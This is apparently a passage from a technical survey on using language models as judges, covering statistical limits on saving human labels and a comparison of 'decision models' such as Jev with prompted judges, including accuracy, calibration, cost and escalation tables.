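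Prediction-powered inference suits a team that can label a fresh sample for each generator, because it requires the labelled answers to be representative of the rest. If a team labels 200 answers to easy questions and then evaluates the generator on hard ones, the judge's average error will differ and the estimate will be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works after such a change as long as s and t stay the same, so it suits a team that runs one judge on batches of varying difficulty.

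### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many answers it grades.

They start from the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. For any unbiased estimate, the judge makes each human label worth at most

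1 / (1 − r²)

labels, and prediction-powered inference with the best λ reaches this limit when the judge has graded enough answers. In terms of the earlier symbols,

r² = p(1 − p)(s + t − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

They then assume that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the generator is right. Under these assumptions, r² is at most 0.5, so one true label used with the judge is worth at most two true labels used alone.

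The assumption is more restrictive than it sounds, because a judge that accepts every answer is already as accurate as the generator. A judge that is no more accurate than this must be wrong in at least half of its rejections. The best possible judge under this condition rejects every incorrect answer and an equal number of correct ones, and it approaches the factor of two as incorrect answers become rare.

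The next table applies the formulas to four invented cases. "Agreement" is the share of verdicts that match the truth.

| s | t | Generator's true rate | Agreement | 100 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.25 | 92.5% | 91% | 106 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 90% | 149 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 60% | 90% | 271 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 90% | 98% | 523 |

The first two judges agree with the truth almost equally often, but the first is nearly useless because it catches so few errors. High agreement alone is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save. A judge with high agreement can also rank generators wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can misstate a generator's pass rate by up to five points in either direction, so without correction it could reverse the order of two generators almost ten points apart.

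The actual saving in labels was usually below the limit. On MMLU, it exceeded a factor of two only for Llama-2-7B, a generator far weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below two for all six generators. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor was then slightly above two for the weaker Llama-3-70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

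The proof has other assumptions that a team might be able to avoid. It covers right-or-wrong scores, although Dorner and colleagues extend the result to probabilities for prediction-powered inference. It also assumes that the human labels come from a random sample of the generator's answers, and that the estimate doesn't use the content of a question to predict where the judge will fail. Sampling separately from different types of question may help a little, though it rarely gained more than a factor of two in Dorner and colleagues' tests. The limit also doesn't apply to a team that reuses error rates measured on older generators, as Jain and colleagues did. Such a team needs no new labels, but it has to assume that the old error rates still hold, and Fiedler's biology example shows that this assumption can fail badly.

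The limit of 2 does not hold for a specialised judge that is better at grading than the generator is at answering. Dorner and colleagues say this can happen when grading is much easier than the task itself, as it is for a verifier with a reference answer, or when there is plenty of data to train an evaluator. If a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. The 7-billion-parameter xVerify was wrong on 2.5% of familiar responses, so for a generator that is wrong 25% of the time, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 20. For a generator that is wrong only 2.5% of the time, the limit is 2 again. A finetuned judge that has to work out the answers itself, and starts from a weaker model than the one it grades, will usually stay below 2.

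The labels used to train a judge offset the labels it saves. Suppose an evaluation would take 1,000 human labels without a judge. The last judge in the table would reduce that to about 190, saving about 810 labels per evaluation. If people had to provide 14,010 labels to train it, the team would need 18 evaluations to save as many labels as the training used. If the training labels come from maths problems with known answers, they take almost no human effort, and the judge starts saving labels with its first evaluation.

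## Can a ready-made decision model replace a custom judge?

A ready-made decision model can replace a custom judge when the verdict can be read directly from the text or when the user can supply a reference answer. It does worse when it has to work through a proof or a program, read a very long input, or explain its verdict. The maker of a decision model trains it once to answer many kinds of question, so users can write their own questions without training it. They still need some labelled examples to find out how often the model is wrong.

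### How a decision model works

A request has two parts. The first, called the state, is the material to judge, either as plain text or as named fields such as "question" and "answer". The second is a list of questions about it. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes the three types of question that Jev, the model that started the category, can answer:

- A Noul question (short for "Bernoulli", after the probability distribution) makes a statement, and the model returns the probability that it is true.
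- A Choice question lists options, and the model returns a probability for each.
- A Score question describes the levels of a scale, and the model returns a position on it.

Li and colleagues, who write the name as JEV, print one of their requests in full. The state contained a ledger entry recording that "Aster0" had delivered 11 crates, and a matching claim. The question was whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open, with a one-sentence definition of each option. Jev gave "supported" a probability of 1. The request used 416 tokens and cost less than two thousandths of a cent.

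Decision models are fast because they don't write. An ordinary language model has to run its network once for every token of its reply. A decision model runs once, gives each option k a score sₖ, and converts the scores to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 0 and −1 for three options become 84%, 11% and 4%. A classification head also turns scores into probabilities, but its developers fix the possible outputs during training. A decision model reads the options from the request, so the same weights can grade factuality in one request and tone in another. TypeSafe, Jev's maker, has not published how Jev computes its scores. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian built a basic decision model from an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by reading how likely it was to write each option next.

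Jev's answers can vary with which of the three question types is used. When Li and colleagues gave Jev 48 judgments as both Choice and Noul questions, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average, and one verdict changed. A team that relies on a probability cut-off should therefore set it for one question type and stick to that type.

### Jev and its followers

TypeSafe launched Jev on 14 September 2026 at $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), says that the training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, optimises for honest probabilities instead of answers that people like or that a program can check. Almeida also mentions a new architecture and a way of producing all the answers at once. The company has not disclosed Jev's size, training data or the details of the method,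 so outsiders can't rule out that Jev was trained on the public tests they use to evaluate it.

In the launch post, Almeida claims that Jev has a low price, matches existing models on suitable tasks, and responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, 40 to 200 times faster than the most advanced models. TypeSafe generally ran its tests from laptops on the US West Coast, near its servers. Li and colleagues confirmed the low price but found a smaller advantage in speed. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, 277 times less than GPT-6, and its median response time was 0.15 seconds, about 13 times faster than GPT-6's 1.89. The researchers had asked GPT-6 for only brief reasoning and a bare verdict, as a team might for routine grading. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidised. The post also says that Jev "can't" hallucinate, but this only means that it writes no text, and it can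 still choose the wrong answer.

Competitors appeared within days. A week after the launch, Willison mentioned Kev, a set of open models that Jared Palmer built on Qwen 3.5. Perplexity and Cloudflare then released the weights of their own models, pplx-decider and Clef, under a permissive licence. By late October, a public leaderboard, the Jev Decision Index, had 228 entries. The top entry, Fastino's GLiDE, also has open weights, but organisations with more than $10 million in revenue need a separate agreement to use it commercially.

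The best open models are now about as accurate as Jev. Li and colleagues ran 21 open models on the 4,850 public judgments they had used for Jev. Jev was right on 88.3% of them and the best open model on 89.0%, and six models were within sampling error of Jev. Most answered in under a quarter of a second on a single H100 card.

OpenAI also offers a decision service, the Decisions API, which entered beta on 6 October and became generally available on 22 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's cheapest models, and returns typed answers about ten times faster than OpenAI's usual interface. A request can include text, images and up to 400 questions. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens, or $0.01 for input it has already stored. Subramanian projected that a full set of tests would cost $7.00 with this service, compared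 with $2.60 with Jev, and left the service out because of the cost. It scored 68% in a JudgeBench pilot, lower than most of the decision models, but the pilot used only 50 pairs.

### Accuracy without a reference answer

Subramanian, who works at Scale AI, compared 14 decision models with four prompted judges on eleven benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy on three of them: JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2, which asks the judge to pick the best of four answers. The last column gives a measure of calibration error (explained below), where lower is better.

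| Judge | Maker | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench with reference | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | Nace AI | 83.7 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 0.024 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid | 84.6 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 93.4 | 0.030 |
| Mercury-Decide | Inception | 79.7 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 0.067 |
| Jev 1.14 | TypeSafe | 82.3 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 91.4 | 0.019 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Perplexity | 81.1 | 87.1 | 76.3 | 93.1 | 0.038 |
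| d1 | Liquid | 77.6 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 92.3 | 0.031 |
| Decision-1 | Microsoft | 74.6 | 86.6 | 75.7 | 91.1 | 0.039 |
| Span-02 | Respan | 77.1 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 0.102 |
| DReX v2.0 | Nace AI | 77.4 | 82.6 | 65.3 | 90.9 | 0.060 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 76.0 | 64.0 | 73.7 | 91.0 | 0.132 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | Perplexity | 70.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 91.4 | 0.041 |
| DReX v1.5 | Nace AI | 69.1 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 90.3 | 0.112 |
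| Clef-flash | Cloudflare | 68.0 | 70.4 | 60.3 | 82.0 | 0.093 |
| Kev-4B | Jared Palmer | 66.6 | 71.8 | 57.3 | 88.0 | 0.058 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | Not tested | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | OpenAI | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 | Not tested | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | OpenAI | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | Not tested | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | Anthropic | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | Not tested | 0.087 |

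Subramanian gave each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two sets of probabilities before taking the verdict. Guessing would therefore score 50% on the first two tests and 25% on RewardBench 2, so these figures cannot be compared with consistent-accuracy scores.

The top five models in the table showed no statistically significant difference from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on any of five tests: the three in the table, the MT-Bench human votes and RM-Bench. This does not show that they are equal to it. On RewardBench 2, pplx-decider scored 6.4 points below GPT-5.6, but with 300 questions and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, that gap was not significant. The evidence for matching GPT-5.6 is stronger for DReX-Max and d1-ultra, because neither scored more than two points below it on any of the five tests and both clearly beat Haiku on the three in the table.

 

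Reasoning judges kept a clear lead on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct. Li and colleagues found that Jev 1.13 scored 14.6 points below GPT-6, and in Subramanian's test Jev 1.14 scored 10.8 points below GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The smaller gap may have little to do with a better model, because Li and colleagues scored each pair of answers in only one order. On 270 of the same pairs, averaging both orders raised Jev 1.13's score from 79.3% to 81.3%.

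Li and colleagues also broke the gap down by skill. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, on refusals and on checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. (Subramanian, citing an earlier version of the study, gives the range as 9 to 20 points.) The gap also varied within a single skill. Both judges got 99 to 100% of pairs right when a program's bug was visible in the text, but Jev fell 21 points behind on programs whose behaviour it had to trace.

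Jev 1.13 was also weak at judging polished wrong answers. On RM-Bench, it scored 85.4% when the two answers had the same style and 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate. GPT-6's score fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

Splitting the judgment into smaller questions helped the weaker models but barely improved the five strongest. Subramanian had Haiku write three to six yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, added six general ones, and averaged the results for each answer. Clef rose from 64.0% to 81.1% on LLMBar, and Kev-4B from 57.3% to 71.0% on RewardBench 2.

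The two studies differ on whether a general leaderboard helps a team choose a judge. Subramanian found a correlation of 0.96 between 12 models' Decision Index scores and their accuracy as judges, while Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.12 across 17 open models. Subramanian's models ranged from very weak to strong, and Li and colleagues mostly tested models near the top. A team can probably use the leaderboard to rule out bad models, but it would have to test the good ones itself.

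### Adding a reference answer

Giving the decision models a reference answer removes most of the gap on JudgeBench. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 solve each problem once, with reasoning, and asked each decision model whether a response's final answer matched GPT-5.6's. Eleven of the 14 models then scored 90.3% to 93.4%, with no significant difference from either reasoning judge. The decision models only had to compare answers because GPT-5.6 had already solved the problems. Six of them also beat GPT-5.6 judging without reasoning by 7 to 9 points, but that comparison is uneven because GPT-5.6 did not get the reference answer.

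The saving depends on how many responses share a reference. If a reference costs R, a decision model's verdict costs c_d and a reasoning judge's verdict costs c_g, grading K responses costs

R + K·c_d with the reference, and K·c_g without it.

With two responses per prompt, as on JudgeBench, grading with Kev-4B and a reference cost $4.47 per 1,000 judgments, against $6.76 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The difference was far larger with 16 responses per prompt. One reference and 16 Jev verdicts cost $0.0051, about as much as one verdict from GPT-5.6 with reasoning, while 16 such GPT-5.6 verdicts cost $0.0827.

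Jev was almost as accurate as GPT-5.6 with reasoning in this best-of-16 test, in which the judge picks one of 16 responses and scores if it is correct. On 180 problems with a single right answer, Jev picked a correct response 90.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, 94.6% for Opus, and 74.4% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning or a reference.

A reference answer is of little use when many answers are acceptable. On the RewardBench 2 questions about following precise instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

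### Calibration

The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups verdicts by their stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose half of a judge's verdicts have 90% confidence and are right 86% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 62% of the time. The error is half of 0.04 plus half of 0.02, or 0.03.

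Jev had the lowest error of any judge, at 0.019, and DReX-Max, d1-ultra and d1 also beat all four prompted judges. Clef did worse than all four, so this kind of model isn't always well calibrated.

It also does not carry over to every task. When Li and colleagues had Jev check general responses for invented facts without any reference, it agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 91%. A correction fitted afterwards on a small sample improved Jev's probabilities on one of three benchmarks and made them worse on the other two.

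### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A team can accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to a better judge, as Huang and colleagues proposed for finetuned judges and GPT-4. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) shows how to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people this way. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models during training. *SCOPE* (2026) lets the user choose an acceptable error rate and rejects verdicts too uncertain to meet it.

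Li and colleagues tested the method with Jev and GPT-6. For a pair of answers, Jev's probability that A is better is the average over both orders:

p̄(A) = ½ [ p(A when A comes first) + 1 − p(B when B comes first) ]

If Jev gives A 90% when A comes first and 80% when B comes first, A's average is 85%. That is below a threshold of 90%, so the pair goes to GPT-6, whose verdict is final.

| Test | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Share sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
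|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 81.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, answers with checkable results | 78.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 70.9 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 89% | 91% |

Combining Jev with GPT-6 beat GPT-6 alone on RewardBench, because the two judges make different mistakes and Jev tends to have low confidence when it is wrong. On the harder tests, the combination roughly matched GPT-6 but saved much less. A team whose cases are mostly hard would save so little that it might as well use GPT-6 for every case.

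The first two rows use a threshold of 90%. For the last two, Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test from 100 labelled pairs. For each pair, let d be 1 if the combination is right and GPT-6 wrong, −1 if the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They chose the lowest threshold that satisfied

d̄ − 1.645·s/√n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. The second term allows for bad luck in a small sample. On the PPE pairs, a threshold of 90% lost exactly two points, which looks acceptable, but the cautious estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so they moved to 95%. In simulations without this allowance, the chosen threshold lost more than two points 40 to 50% of the time. With it, the figure was about 5%.

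The first judge's confidence needs to indicate when it is likely to be wrong. With pplx-decider as the first judge, Subramanian matched Opus on LLMBar while sending Opus only 17% of cases. Kev-4B had to send 80% to get within a point of Opus. Even a good first judge needs labels from the task at hand to set the threshold for sending cases, since a threshold set on a small sample of RewardBench 2 led Jev to send none. No threshold helps when both judges make the same mistake, and GPT-6 also got 15 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that Jev got wrong.

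### Missing reasoning and long inputs

Kev-4B's weights and base model are public, so Subramanian could test whether its poor JudgeBench score came from its size or from its lack of reasoning. He compared it with Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of the same size from the same family. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored about the same as Kev-4B with a checklist on four of five tests. With up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, it reached 84.0% on JudgeBench, 15.7 points above Kev-4B and level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

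This is good evidence that a small model's main handicap is having no room to reason. Enlarging Kev from 4 to 9 billion parameters added at most three points. Training also matters. pplx-flash, about the same size and from the same base family, did four points better than Kev-4B with a checklist. But with reasoning, Qwen took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

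Even the strongest decision models have trouble with long inputs. On 243 pairs with contexts of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, Jev and pplx-decider both scored 70.8%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Opus scored 71.8%, so other models can have this problem too. Kev-4B scored 78.0% on the shortest inputs, but its score fell by about 20 points when the length doubled. d1-ultra and Microsoft's Decision-1 reject inputs longer than 32,000 tokens.

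The 14 models also varied widely in how easily text aimed at the judge could change their decisions, so a team should test a model for this before using it on text from outsiders.

### Verdicts without explanations

A decision model gives no reasons, so if it marks a reply as biased, the user can't see which phrase was responsible. Willison considers this a step backwards and worries about hidden bias, for example if an employer used Jev to rank job applicants. Jev put Cupertino first and East Palo Alto last when given the question "Good city?" for each city in the San Francisco Bay Area.

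Willison points out that written explanations are not fully reliable either, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. They can still help a reviewer find a mistake, since it is easy to notice when an explanation misquotes the answer, whereas a probability such as 0.93 includes no reasoning to check.

Users can recover some of this by asking narrower questions. Separate verdicts on correctness, completeness and instruction-following at least show which criterion an answer failed. Users can also change one detail, such as a name or a city, and see whether the verdict changes. Running thousands of these tests with Jev costs a few cents.

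### Tasks that still favour a custom judge

Cost is rarely a reason to train a judge if a decision model is accurate enough. Jev costs $0.000044 per verdict on short texts, so the finetuned judge in the earlier break-even example, which costs $0.0005 per verdict, would never pay for itself.

A custom judge makes more sense when the right verdict depends on conventions that are hard to write down. A hospital or a translation company may have thousands of past decisions that reflect its own standards, and a judge trained on them can pick up patterns that no instruction mentions. Neither study tested this. Li and colleagues did not cover specialised professional fields, and their closest comparison is with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model finetuned on general preferences. Skywork-Reward-V2 beat Jev on RewardBench, 94.0% to 92.5%, but lost on JudgeBench, 71.1% to 78.6%.

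Custom training also suits judges that must write feedback, such as comments on a student's program, and judges that need to run calculations or reason at length before deciding. CoSineVerifier, the small finetuned verifier that uses tools, is of the second kind.

A team with its own labels can combine the two approaches by finetuning a decision model. The small in-house judge in *Our Own Jev* took less than one GPU-hour to train. Kev-4B is itself a LoRA adapter on an ordinary Qwen model, and its training data contained no human preferences between answers. That training still raised accuracy on LLMBar by 21.9 points over the base model and cut calibration error from 0.204 to 0.058.
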